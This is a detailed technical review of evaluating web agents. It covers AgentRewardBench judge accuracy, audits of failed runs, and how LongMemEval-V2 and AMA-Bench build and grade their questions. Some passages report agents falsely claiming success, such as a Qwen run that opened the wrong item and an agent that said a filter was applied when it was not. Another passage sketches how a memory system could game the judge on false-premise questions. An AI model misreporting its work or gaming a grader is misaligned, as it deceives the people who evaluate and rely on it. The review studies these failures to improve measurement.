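The rules report about two-thirds as many successes as the experts found (recall divided by precision is 55.9 / 83.8, or about 0.67). The GPT-4o judge reports about a fifth more than the experts did.

No judge in this test reached 70% precision, and Lù and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not yet a reliable way to measure agents. Precision was low partly because the agents failed most of their runs. The GPT-4o judge passed only 13% of the failed runs, but failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one, so those mistakes made up 30% of its passes. If it made errors at the same rates on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, its precision would be 96%. Low precision matters most when someone uses a judge to select a weak agent's runs for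 training, because many of the selected runs will be failures.

### Where the rules and the judge go wrong

The results differ widely between benchmarks. The table gives percentages for the same two evaluators.

| Benchmark | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | Judge: precision | Judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 79.0 | 53.8 | 70.2 | 89.1 |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2 | 58.2 | 63.0 | 86.1 |
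| WorkArena | 100.0 | 91.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3 | 38.5 | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| AssistantBench | 25.0 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 87.5 |

The AssistantBench figures are based on only eight runs that the experts judged successful. The benchmark's rules passed four runs, and the experts agreed with one of them. On WorkArena, the validators passed 34 of the 37 successful runs and none of the failed ones, but on WorkArena++ they missed more than 60% of the successes. The validators may reject valid solutions to the longer tasks, or the experts may have overlooked a missing step in a long run. Lù and colleagues do not distinguish between these explanations.

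Some of WebArena's misses come from its exact-match check. In one case, the check failed an agent that correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

The next table gives success rates on WebArena. The last two columns come from Xue and colleagues, who ran WebJudge on the same recordings.

| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o judge | WebJudge, GPT-4o | WebJudge, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
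| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% | 52.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% | 30.3% | 14.5% |

The rules underestimate Claude's success rate by 24 points but Qwen's by only four. This shrinks Claude's lead over Qwen from 22 points to one and moves Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. The ranking would stay the same if every agent lost the same share of its successes. Differences in how the agents phrase their answers might explain the uneven losses, but Lù and colleagues don't test this. The GPT-4o judge also ranks Qwen above the GPT-4o agent, so replacing the rules with that judge would not have corrected the order. However, each agent attempted fewer than 80 of these tasks, and GPT-4o's nine-point lead over Qwen in the experts' grading amounts to seven runs.

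When the judge wrongly passes a run, it has often relied on the agent's own account. In one VisualWebArena run, the task was to open the item in the second row and second column. Qwen opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated this. In a WorkArena++ run, the agent failed several times to apply a filter, then reported that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim.

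Other mistakes come from small differences between the task and what the agent did. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box only added it to the basket, but the judge counted this as a purchase. In a third case, an agent found the driving time but reported the task as impossible. The judge passed the run because the time was on the screen.

### Accessibility tree or screenshot

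Lù and colleagues also varied the judge's input. The judge always received the goal and the agent's actions and reasoning. Depending on the version, it also received the last page's accessibility tree, its screenshot, both or neither. The results below are for a judge using GPT-4o mini.

| Last page given as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
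| Tree and screenshot | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge with no view of the page had almost the same precision as the others. It seems to have relied mostly on the agent's account, which would explain why a false account so often misled it. Seeing the page helped judges recognise more of the successes.

The tree also raised recall by about three to five points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL as judges. The effect on precision was small and inconsistent. GPT-4o was more precise with the tree, and Claude with the screenshot. Even on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, a screenshot raised Claude's precision by about four points but lowered GPT-4o's by two.

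Lù and colleagues suggest that giving the judge both forms distracts it, because precision was 2.4 points lower than with the screenshot alone. But recall was 3.4 points higher with both, and the results come from one small model, so this is weak evidence.

The more important limit is that all four versions show only the end of the run. Dong and colleagues had their model annotators judge runs with the screenshots from every step, and then without them. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its 150 verdicts and Claude Sonnet changed 13. Among the runs recorded as failures, GPT-5.5 recognised eight correct ones, down from 14, and Claude recognised six, down from ten. So a full set of screenshots seems to matter more than the comparison of last pages suggests, although the models and questions also differed.

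### Side effects and loops

The experts found side effects in about 72 of the 1,106 test runs. The GPT-4o judge with the tree flagged 91.7% of these, but its precision was 7.7%. It flagged around 860 runs in total, including about three-quarters of those without side effects. Flagging every run would have given a precision of 6.5%.

In a controlled test, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that recall alone can credit a judge with detecting faults it could not see. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that read only the request and the reply had the same input as for the correct run. It still scored between 34% and 76% recall on those faults, because it also flagged correct runs at those rates. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of those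 four types and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Real websites are messier than this test, but its remedy, reporting how often a judge flags correct runs, is easy to adopt.

Judges were much better at detecting repetition than side effects. GPT-4o found 96.9% of the runs with loops, at a precision of 80.4%. A loop is visible in the list of actions, whereas recognising a side effect requires knowing which actions the user would have wanted.

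### WebJudge and newer judges

WebJudge, which selects relevant screenshots and ignores the agent's final answer, was more precise on these runs than the judges in the original test. With GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the same model reading the accessibility tree. WebJudge-7B, a small trained version, reached 75.7%. With o4-mini, WebJudge reached 82.0%, almost matching the precision of the official rules.

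The o4-mini version's higher precision came with lower recall. Its precision and reported success rates imply that it found about 58% of the successes on WebArena, 52% on VisualWebArena and only nine of 52 on WorkArena++. Some WorkArena++ tasks end with an answer or a statement that the task is impossible, so a judge that ignores the final answer may be unable to confirm them. Although this was the most precise version of WebJudge, its success rates were off by an average of 10.5 points across the three benchmarks, compared with 9.8 for the rules and 5.9 for WebJudge with GPT-4o.

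Newer models show the same pattern. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs. The experts had labelled 32% of these runs as successes. The judges received a shortened accessibility tree of the last page and shortened reasoning, but no screenshots.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 25% |
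| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 12% |

All three are more precise than any judge in the 2025 test, but they underestimate the agents' success rate, as the rules do. The runs and prompts differed, so the models may explain only part of the change. The judges may also have been right not to mark a run successful when the shortened record lacked evidence.

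Much of the problem seems to be the pass threshold. Each judge gave a probability of success, and Subramanian counted anything above 50% as a pass. If one picks a successful run and a failed run at random, Opus gives the successful one the higher probability about 93% of the time. Since it separates the two quite well, a lower threshold should recover many of the missed successes, with some loss of precision. Side effects remained hard for all of these judges.

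### Disputed expert labels

All these figures depend on the experts' labels being correct. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labelled as successes and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines. They also found that the agent used up its step limit before it stopped in 707 of the 1,302 runs. The experts had labelled 44 of those 707 as successes.

If eight in 30 were typical, about 79 of the 295 test runs labelled successes would really be failures. If the official rules had rejected all 79, the best case for them, their recall would rise from 56% to 76%, and they would still miss almost a quarter of the real successes. That calculation extrapolates a long way from a small sample, and Rosset and colleagues' guidelines are stricter than the single question the experts answered about whether the agent achieved the goal. For example, a run fails under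 the guidelines if it has unrequested side effects, which AgentRewardBench records separately. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as success.

### A second look at 150 failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. They sampled 93 from AgentRewardBench, spread across the agents, and 57 from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. They had first used eight other runs to calibrate their instructions.

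GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently reviewed all 150 runs. They labelled each as a genuine failure, a false negative, a broken task that no agent could have completed, or unclear. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 runs on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they had agreed. When both groups of people agreed, their label was final. When they disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. The other 46 runs kept the label the models had agreed on.

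| Benchmark | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same percentage for different reasons. In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book, but the rules marked the run as a failure. A more flexible answer check would fix this. On AssistantBench, one agent got an error from the search engine DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. Changing the answer check would not have helped, and counting the run as a success would be wrong. The tester should fix the search problems and run the task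 again.

The expert labels in AgentRewardBench support the WebArena figure. The experts judged that 55 (24%) of the 229 WebArena runs that the rules rejected were successes. Their labels agree less well with Dong and colleagues' review on WorkArena, where the experts found three wrongly rejected runs, all by Claude. Dong and colleagues reviewed 24 runs, which make up most of WorkArena's recorded failures, so they probably saw some of those three and reached a different verdict.

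The overall rate also depends on who does the judging. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts was 7.7% when judged by Claude, 13.5% by GPT-5.5, and 13.5% and 20.2% by the two groups of people. These runs are harder than average because they include every case on which the models disagreed, but the range is still wide enough that the overall rate of 15.3% is only approximate. Its 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for sampling error, is 10.4% to 22.0%.

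Among the 122 genuine failures, the most common cause was repeating an action that had no effect. One WorkArena agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues propose that a program could find these cases by scanning the recording for repeated actions that don't change the screen. The program would need testing first, because a slow page can also look unchanged for several steps.

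### Correcting a score of 60%

Suppose an agent scores 60% on WebArena. If 21.7% of its recorded failures were really successes, its corrected score would be

60 + 0.217 × 40 ≈ 69%

This would be a large correction, but the 21.7% is based on five runs out of 23. Its 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 42%, which would put the corrected score between 64% and 77%. The tasks also came from a sample that gives extra weight to rare types of check, so even a precise rate might not apply to the full benchmark.

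A larger problem is that Dong and colleagues audited no recorded successes. The AgentRewardBench experts did, and they rejected 17 of the 81 WebArena runs that the rules had passed. Removing the same share of this agent's passes would take away 12.6 points:

60 − 0.21 × 60 + 0.217 × 40 ≈ 56%

The correction now lowers the score. False positives are more common in some benchmarks than in others. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a review of every run that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed for one set of agents, and the review found no false positives. For WebArena, though, a correction that adds missed successes without removing false ones can raise a score that should be lowered.

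The error rates also come from agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025, and they cannot all still apply. In AgentRewardBench, WebArena's rules passed 53.8% of the real successes and 8.9% of the real failures. At those rates, an agent would have to succeed on 114% of tasks to score 60%. Agents now score above 70%, so the rules must be passing a larger share of their correct runs. Newer agents may give shorter answers that match the stored text more often, or their developers may have adapted them to the checks.

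For a usable correction, experts would have to label random samples of the same agent's passes and failures, which takes more work than auditing 23 runs. If the error rates were near those above, labelling 100 of each would still leave a standard error of about three points from the labelling sample alone.

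## LongMemEval-V2: how questions are written from recorded runs

AgentRewardBench uses recorded runs to test graders. LongMemEval-V2, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, uses them as source material for questions about websites that the system under test never opens. One question is which fields on a form are compulsory. Every question has a stored answer, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging a run. But people still had to choose the questions, find the recordings that contain the answers and decide which replies count as correct.

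LongMemEval-V2 tests memory systems, which store past experience and retrieve the relevant parts later. A memory system takes in the recorded runs one at a time, before it receives the question. It then returns text and images that should help with the question, and the testing software cuts these off after 200,000 tokens. A second model, called the reader, writes the answer. The main tests always use Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, as the reader, so that differences in scores come from the memory systems.

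This separation is incomplete. A memory system can add its own notes, and the procedure doesn't stop it from working out the answer and writing it there. Wu and colleagues instruct one of their own systems to tell the reader when a question rests on a false assumption. A score can therefore reflect how well the model inside the memory system reasons, as well as how well the system finds evidence.

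### 1,540 runs with edited instructions

The recordings cover 599 runs on WebArena's shop, admin system and forum, and 941 on ServiceNow, where the agents attempted tasks from WorkArena and WorkArena++. Wu and colleagues left out WebArena's Wikipedia, map and GitLab sites because they found fewer site-specific quirks to ask about there. Each recording contains the accessibility tree, a screenshot and the agent's next action for every state. The runs average 28.1 states, or about 43,000 in total.

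GPT-5-mini produced 73.1% of the runs and GPT-5.2 another 22.9%. The remaining 4.0% came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, mainly on the hardest WorkArena++ tasks. Many runs were already available from WebArena's public leaderboard, but some lacked screenshots, and many were very short because they came from agents specialised for WebArena.

The 52% success rate of these runs is a poor measure of the agents' abilities, because Wu and colleagues repeated attempts to get successful runs and at first wanted one success and one failure for each task. The recorded outcomes also appear to be the original benchmarks' verdicts. If so, some runs marked as failures probably succeeded, as the AgentRewardBench experts found for WebArena. A memory system that relied on a wrong verdict might ignore a good route through the site, although the error doesn't change what the pages displayed.

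Wu and colleagues also edited many of the task texts. One WorkArena++ task was to find when the warranty on an employee's laptop expires. The original text told the agent to open "Hardware Assets" under "Portfolios", filter the list by the employee's name and read the "Warranty expiration" field. The edited text asks only for the date. With the original text, a memory system could answer a question about where ServiceNow keeps warranty dates without using the agent's recorded clicks. The researchers also removed copies of the original text from the recorded states.

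The edits can make the agents look more knowledgeable than they were. An agent that followed written directions to "Hardware Assets" now seems to have known the way. Some hints may also remain. An agent could have restated the directions in its recorded thoughts, and the prompts for one of the researchers' own memory systems include those thoughts.

### Five kinds of question

The questions cover five abilities that Wu et al. would expect an experienced colleague to have. The first three examples below are shortened from the benchmark, and the last two are illustrations based on facts about ServiceNow's forms.

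| Ability | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static state recall: what pages contain | Which fields are compulsory on the forum's form for a new post? | Title, Forum |
| Dynamic state tracking: what an action changes | After you narrow a shop category by price, which two links appear after the selected range? | Remove This Item, Clear All |
| Workflow knowledge: how to do common tasks | "My Orders" displays items 1 to 10 of 37. Which link should you click first to reach the oldest orders: 2, 3, 4, Next or Last? | 4 |
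| Environment gotchas: recurring pitfalls | A colleague sends a screenshot of an incident that won't save after they set it to "Resolved". What is wrong? | "Resolution notes" has become compulsory and is still empty |
| Premise awareness: false assumptions | What does the "Resolve" button at the top right of a new change request do? | The form has no such button |

Pitfall questions come with a screenshot and are written as messages from an inexperienced worker. The others are text only, with true/false, multiple-choice or short answers. The false-premise questions are altered versions of static, dynamic and workflow questions. The example in the table is based on a real question about which button appears on the incident form but not on the change-request form.

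Some questions require both knowledge of the site and general reasoning. For example, arithmetic shows that 37 orders at ten per page take up four pages, but only the recordings show that the oldest orders come last and that the page has a direct link to page 4.

On average, a question needs evidence from 1.4 runs, and none needs more than five. A dynamic or workflow question may need many states from the same run.

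The published accuracy figures are consistent with 189 static, 127 dynamic, 106 workflow and 29 pitfall questions, with each false-premise question counted under the ability it was adapted from. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, an independent study based on the released data, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) count 156 questions that need an LLM judge. These should be all the false-premise questions and all but one of the pitfall questions, which implies about 128 false-premise questions, or 28% of the benchmark. With only 29 pitfall questions, one answer changes the score for that ability by more than three percentage points.

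### Keeping the questions that models got wrong

One graduate student and three undergraduates wrote the questions after using the sites and reading through the runs. At least one other annotator checked each question, its answer and its evidence.

The annotators then tested the candidate questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 without giving them the recordings. The models often answered correctly from general knowledge of the public versions of Magento, Postmill and ServiceNow. The annotators dropped many of these questions and rewrote others until the models failed. For a question to be kept, at least two of the four models had to answer it incorrectly, so the other two might still answer it from general knowledge.

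To write multiple-choice questions, annotators asked the models a question without options, then used some of their wrong answers as the incorrect choices. This is a sensible method, since a well-informed outsider might believe those answers. However, they reflect the errors of four particular models, and a newer model may easily reject some of them.

The filtering seems to have worked reasonably well. Wu and colleagues gave seven models only the questions, excluding those with false premises, and the best model answered 14.1% correctly. The models could reply "UNKNOWN", though, so some might have scored higher if they had been required to guess.

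This selection tends to remove questions about ordinary facts, which an experienced colleague would know but a model is likely to know already. The remaining questions concentrate on places where these sites differ from their public versions, or where the models' assumptions were wrong. So a memory system that scores badly might still work well for everyday tasks if the model using it already knows Magento.

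"UNKNOWN" and a wrong answer both score zero, so only the reader's instructions discourage it from guessing. Yang and colleagues mention 69 multiple-choice questions with answers of one to five characters. If each had five options and one right answer, guessing would get about 14 right, which is 3% of the benchmark. All the systems share the same reader, so guessing should affect their scores more than their ranking.

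### The answer must be visible in a screenshot

A run counts as evidence for a question only if the answer is visible in one or more of the run's screenshots. Annotators could use the accessibility tree to find promising states, but an answer that appeared only in the tree didn't count. Wu and colleagues adopted this rule even though the tree sometimes shows information more clearly, especially hidden labels and structured fields.

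The question about the forum's form passes the test. In the recorded state, the tree marks the title box as "required", and the labels "Title" and "Forum" have asterisks that a person can see. Without the asterisks, the question would not be allowed, even if the tree still contained the word "required".

The rule excludes several kinds of knowledge that a web agent could use. On the Magento dashboard described earlier, the tree indicates that the "All Store Views" button opens a menu, but a question about this would need a visible arrow or a later screenshot with the menu open. Text further down a page is excluded unless the agent scrolled to it. Page addresses are stored but don't normally appear in screenshots, so the rule also excludes most direct links to useful pages, even though knowing them could save an agent many clicks.

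In return, the rule keeps out tree entries that no user can see, and it lets a person check any answer by looking at the pictures.

Memory systems that store only text could be at a disadvantage, because the rule doesn't require the answer to appear in the tree as well. The disadvantage is probably small for questions with short answers. Yang and colleagues searched the text of the recorded pages in the 100-run collections for the answers to the 295 questions that code can grade, and found at least one match for 280. But some of these matches are coincidences, because an answer such as "4" appears on many pages unrelated to the question.

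A text search can't identify the evidence for an answer because too many pages match by coincidence, so finding it requires looking at the pages. Yang and colleagues divided the runs into 1,889 page visits, and each contained text that matched the answers to between 18 and 91 questions. For 205 of the 295 questions, the answer matched more than eight page visits.

### Finding the runs that contain an answer

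An answer-bearing trajectory is a stored run that contains evidence needed to answer a given question. While writing a question, the annotators noted the runs where they found the answer. These notes were not enough to build the test, because a run they hadn't noted might contain the same answer, and adding it as padding would make the question easier than intended.

Wu and colleagues therefore had Codex search the recordings for further evidence. It worked on small batches of similar questions, narrowed down the runs by task, address and summary, and then inspected the likely ones. The instructions set a different standard for each kind of question:

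- For a static question, the run must show the relevant page, field or value.
- For a dynamic question, it must show the page before and after the change. A run of a similar task isn't enough.
- For a workflow question, it must show the main steps.
- Codex had to treat every pitfall question as high-risk, because the evidence is often subtle.

Codex could mark a run as uncertain. When a question needed several pieces of evidence, such as two forms to compare, Codex listed the suitable runs for each piece separately. Failed runs counted the same as successful ones.

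People then settled the uncertain cases and checked the runs chosen to supply the answers. This check protects against runs that Codex wrongly included, but does much less about runs it missed. Wu and colleagues report no estimate of how many it missed. When they gave the labelled runs directly to Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, it answered 89.7% of the questions with true premises. This is good evidence that the labelled runs contain the answers, but the test did not cover the unlabelled runs.

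A missed run can't cause a correct answer to fail, because the grader checks only the answer. But it can make a question easier and distort an analysis of why systems fail. For example, if a system retrieves an unlabelled run that contains the answer and the reader then makes a mistake, the error could be wrongly attributed to retrieval.

### Haystacks of 100 and 500 runs

A system has to find the evidence in a collection of runs called a haystack. Wu and colleagues built haystacks in two sizes.

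LongMemEval-V2 first looked for a small set of runs that together answer all the questions. For each piece of evidence, a program chose one run containing the answer, preferring runs that also served other questions. After trying many combinations, it chose 44 runs for the WebArena sites and 49 for ServiceNow. A few false-premise questions have no run of their own, since nothing on a site directly answers a question about a button that doesn't exist. Those questions use the runs chosen for the questions they were adapted from.

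The program added other runs to each small haystack until it had 100. It favoured varied tasks, runs that contain answers to few questions, and a roughly even split between successes and failures. There are two small haystacks, one shared by all the WebArena questions and one by all the ServiceNow questions. The program also shuffled the runs, so their order doesn't show which observation is more recent. These haystacks don't test knowledge of recent changes to a site, such as a redesign that moved a menu.

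In the medium version, each question has its own haystack of about 500 runs. The program kept the runs containing the answer that it had already chosen for that question, then added padding runs that were not labelled as containing the answer. The average haystack length rises from about 25 million tokens to 115 million.

The medium version may be harder because it has more irrelevant runs and possibly fewer copies of the answer. In the small version, a run included for one question can happen to answer another, but the medium version excludes such runs. A drop in score from small to medium therefore doesn't measure the effect of length alone.

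The medium haystacks also overlap heavily. There are only 599 WebArena runs, so if the padding comes from the same sites as the question, any two 500-run WebArena haystacks share at least 401 runs. Yang and colleagues found 222 and 211 distinct medium haystacks for the two groups of sites. These 433 haystacks are different selections from the same recordings, so they vary much less than 433 separate histories would.

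### Matching 295 answers by rule

The reader must put its final answer in a marked box. For 295 questions, code converts the box's contents and the reference answer to a standard form and compares them. It has separate rules for phrases, ordered phrases, single choices and multiple choices.

LongMemEval-V2 has milder forms of two of WebArena's weaknesses. According to Yang and colleagues, the phrase rule tests whether the answer contains the reference phrases, not whether the two lists match. If this rule grades the question about compulsory fields, a reader that listed every field on the form would pass. If the reader leaves out the box, the code uses the whole response, so a reply that mentioned the right phrases without choosing them as its answer could also pass.

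The rule can also produce false negatives. It deletes punctuation without leaving a space, which joins a phrase to the text on the other side of a quotation mark or equals sign. Yang and colleagues found this problem when they applied the rule to accessibility trees, which contain many of these marks. The problem should matter less for a boxed answer of two or three words.

### What the GPT-5.2 judge accepts

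GPT-5.2 grades the remaining 156 answers. Its prompt contains the question's text, the reference answer, the reader's full response and the boxed answer. The prompt doesn't include the recorded runs or the screenshot that accompanies a pitfall question, so GPT-5.2 can check whether an answer agrees with the reference but not whether the reference is right.

For false-premise questions, the judge's instructions are strict about some replies and lenient about others. Applied to the "Resolve" button that a change request doesn't have, they give these results:

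| Reply | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The change-request form has no "Resolve" button. | Pass |
| I have no access to your ServiceNow instance, so I can't verify this. | Pass |
| UNKNOWN | Fail |
| It closes the request. | Fail |
| The form has no such button, but pressing it closes the request. | Fail |

Passing the second reply is hard to justify. It is honest and doesn't mislead the user, but the same is true of "UNKNOWN". Neither reply identifies the false assumption or shows any knowledge of the site. A reader that gave the second reply to every question would pass all of the roughly 128 false-premise questions and score about 28% without using any recordings.

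The reader doesn't normally do this, because it is instructed to reply "UNKNOWN" when it doesn't know. Without any recordings it scored 1.3%. But when a memory system found no evidence, its notes could lead the reader to say that it can't check the user's live site. The reader would then gain a point whenever the premise happened to be false, and would lose no points on the other questions, since "UNKNOWN" never scores. Cautiously worded notes could also have this effect by accident.

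The judge gives a short reason with each verdict, so testers could easily measure the effect by counting the passes that rely on the lack of access and reporting the score without those passes.

Under the instructions for pitfall questions, an answer passes if it contains at least one correct point from the reference and contradicts none of the others. Suppose the reference for the incident that won't save has two points: "Resolution notes" is empty, and the field is on another tab. An answer that gives only the first point passes, which seems fair because the colleague could probably find the field.

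The same rule also accepts less useful answers. An answer could name the empty field and then advise the colleague to delete the incident and start again. This bad advice contradicts neither point in the reference, so the answer should pass. A long list of possible causes has a good chance of including the right one, although the judge is supposed to reject generic answers. But a correct explanation that the annotators didn't think of fails, because only points in the reference count. A pass means that the answer contained a correct clue, not that the colleague could follow the advice and succeed.

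The benchmark's predecessor, *LongMemEval* (2024), tests memory of chat histories and is stricter about incomplete answers. For most question types, it tells its judge to reject an answer that has only part of the required information.

LongMemEval-V2 does not report how often its GPT-5.2 judge agrees with people. The original LongMemEval did check this, and its GPT-4o judge gave the right verdict on 179 of 180 answers across three types of question. That result doesn't carry over to LongMemEval-V2, because deciding whether a reply contains a fact from a chat is easier than deciding whether it captures part of an insight without contradicting the rest.

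The judge grades 156 of the questions, or 35%. If it were wrong on 10% of them, and all the errors went in one direction, the overall score would be off by about 3.5 points. People could measure the judge's error rate with modest effort by grading all 156 answers from one or two systems and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. Until someone does, a separate score for the 295 rule-graded questions is the safer figure. Yang and colleagues use only those questions in their own experiments, but the set includes no false-premise questions and only one pitfall question.

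## LongMemEval-V2 and AMA-Bench: how well systems answer from recordings

With the best memory system that Wu and colleagues tested, LongMemEval-V2's reader answered 74.9% of questions correctly from 100 stored runs and 70.1% from about 500. A wrong answer can mean that the memory system missed the right run or returned the wrong page from it, or that the reader misunderstood the page. To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues first ran control tests that removed parts of the search.

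### Control tests with the right runs supplied

In the control tests, models answered directly, with no memory system in between. The tests left out the false-premise questions.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| The complete runs that contain the answer | 59.6% | 65.3% |
| Short slices of those runs, plus notes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
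| The complete runs as files, searched with Codex | not tested | 89.7% |

The question-only test measures what a model already knows. Kimi K2.5, the best of the seven other models that took it, scored only 14.1%.

A model given the complete runs does not have to search among them, so its remaining errors should come from failing to find the right page or misreading it. But some runs exceeded the models' input limits, so a model may not have received the page with the answer. Yang and colleagues put the median run length at about 104,000 tokens.

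Supplying slices also removes the search within a run. Each slice contains the state where an annotator found the answer and the states just before and after it. The models received the slices together with notes, written by a language model, that summarise procedures and pitfalls from the run. With both, scores rose by more than 20 points. The test doesn't separate their effects, but the slices probably caused most of the gain on questions about what pages contain. Qwen3.5-9B's score on those questions rose from 56.6% to 90.8%, while its score on workflow questions rose only from 71.8% to 75.0%.

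Codex had to find the right pages itself and still reached 89.7%. Searching files and opening screenshots one at a time seems to make up for not knowing where the answer is. But Codex ran GPT-5.4-mini at a higher reasoning setting than the other tests did, which could explain its 3.4-point lead over slices and notes.

### Accuracy and delay in the main experiment

In the main experiment, the memory system searches, and Qwen3.5-9B answers from the material the system returns. The delay is the time the memory system takes to respond to a question.

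| Memory system | Accuracy, 100 runs | Delay | Accuracy, 500 runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval of slices | 42.8% | 0.1 s | 38.1% | 0.1 s |
| Plain retrieval of slices and notes | 51.0% | 0.2 s | 45.9% | 0.3 s |
| AgentRunbook-R | 58.6% | 26.9 s | 57.0% | 25.8 s |
| Codex | 69.9% | 177.2 s | 68.7% | 185.8 s |
| AgentRunbook-C | 74.9% | 108.3 s | 70.1% | 139.9 s |

Plain retrieval compares the question with every stored slice and returns the six closest in meaning. This works badly when a question needs evidence from two places. AgentRunbook-R, one of Wu and colleagues' own systems, has a language model write several searches. For the question about which button appears on the incident form but not on the change-request form, the model wrote one search for each form. The system also searches a collection of notes and a collection of short descriptions of what each action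 changed.

AgentRunbook-C, their other system, gives Codex summaries of all the runs, a script for inspecting a single run, and a written procedure for finding evidence. Codex returns a few page states and a note. In one published example, Codex wrote in the note that the forum's form marks "Title" and "Forum" as required. That was the answer to the question, so the reader only had to copy it. AgentRunbook-C's score therefore partly measures how well GPT-5.4-mini, the model inside Codex, answers questions.

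This also makes the two AgentRunbook systems hard to compare, because AgentRunbook-R uses the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B to write its searches. The 16-point gap on 100 runs could come from the stronger model or from file search being a better method than retrieval. The reported delays are not fully comparable either, because they leave out the model calls AgentRunbook-R makes when it stores a run. It makes one call for every change of state, or roughly 2,700 for 100 runs of average length, while AgentRunbook-C only copies files at that stage.

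Comparing AgentRunbook-C with plain Codex is fairer because both use the same model. AgentRunbook-C was faster on both collections. Its five-point lead in accuracy on the 100-run collection is statistically significant, but its six-question lead on the 500-run collection is not.

### Parts that made little difference or did harm

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of each system to see what each part contributed. Without the inspection script, AgentRunbook-C's accuracy on 500 runs rose from 70.1% to 71.8%, but its delay grew from 140 to 183 seconds. Without the run summaries, its accuracy on 100 runs hardly changed, at 74.7%, but its delay grew from 108 to 155 seconds. The script and summaries seem to save time more than they improve answers.

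The written procedure mattered more. When Wu and colleagues removed it but kept the script and summaries, accuracy on 500 runs fell to 64.1%, below that of plain Codex, which had no extra tools, and the delay rose to 232 seconds.

Removing the notes from AgentRunbook-R lowered its score by less than one point on 100 runs but by seven points on 500. Removing the slices lowered it by 16 and 23 points, respectively, which suggests that notes can add to the original pages but are a poor replacement for them.

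Neither AgentRunbook system clearly improved on simpler methods for the 29 pitfall questions, such as why a colleague's incident won't save. On 100 runs, plain Codex got 17 right and AgentRunbook-C got 14. Plain retrieval with notes got 12 and AgentRunbook-R got 9. Differences this small could be due to chance. Codex got only 15 right even in the control test that supplied the right runs, so better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The model may not connect the colleague's screenshot with the recorded failure, or the judge may be rejecting sound explanations that the annotators didn't think of.

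Wu and colleagues classed many of the other wrong answers as reading errors, where the returned material included a run with the answer but the reader still failed. This broad category includes cases where the memory system returned the wrong page from the right run, and cases where the answer's text appeared somewhere by coincidence. In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for systems that remember facts about a user across chat sessions. When those systems failed, the evidence was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing.

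### Screenshots combined with the accessibility tree

To choose the form of the slices, Wu and colleagues varied three settings for plain retrieval: whether a slice contained screenshots, accessibility trees or both; whether it included one, two or three states on each side of the central one; and whether the system returned three, six or nine slices. Retrieval worked best with six slices, each containing both screenshots and accessibility trees, with one state on each side of the central one.

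The paper gives no scores for the other combinations, so it is unclear by how much screenshots and trees together won. It also mentions no separate set of questions for making this choice, so the choice may partly fit the benchmark's own questions. The screenshots probably helped the reader more than they helped the search, because the search used a text model. That model took in only the first 4,096 tokens of each entry, so text far down a long page may not have affected which slices it found.

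### AMA-Bench: twelve questions about one run

AMA-Bench tests memory of a single run. Zhao and colleagues had annotators write 12 questions that can be answered from the log alone for each of 208 runs. The web part has 372 questions about 31 WebArena runs by an agent using GPT-4.1. These runs average 25 steps and 34,000 tokens. The rest covers games, household simulations, programming, database queries and general research tasks.

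In one web run, the agent had to star the eight most-starred projects on GitLab and ran out of steps. One question is when the page title first contained "most starred repositoriesstars", and why. The answer is step 15, because at step 14 the agent typed new text without clearing the old. Another is why a keyword search couldn't reproduce the ranking by stars. The answer is that this ordering exists only in GitLab's "Explore" view.

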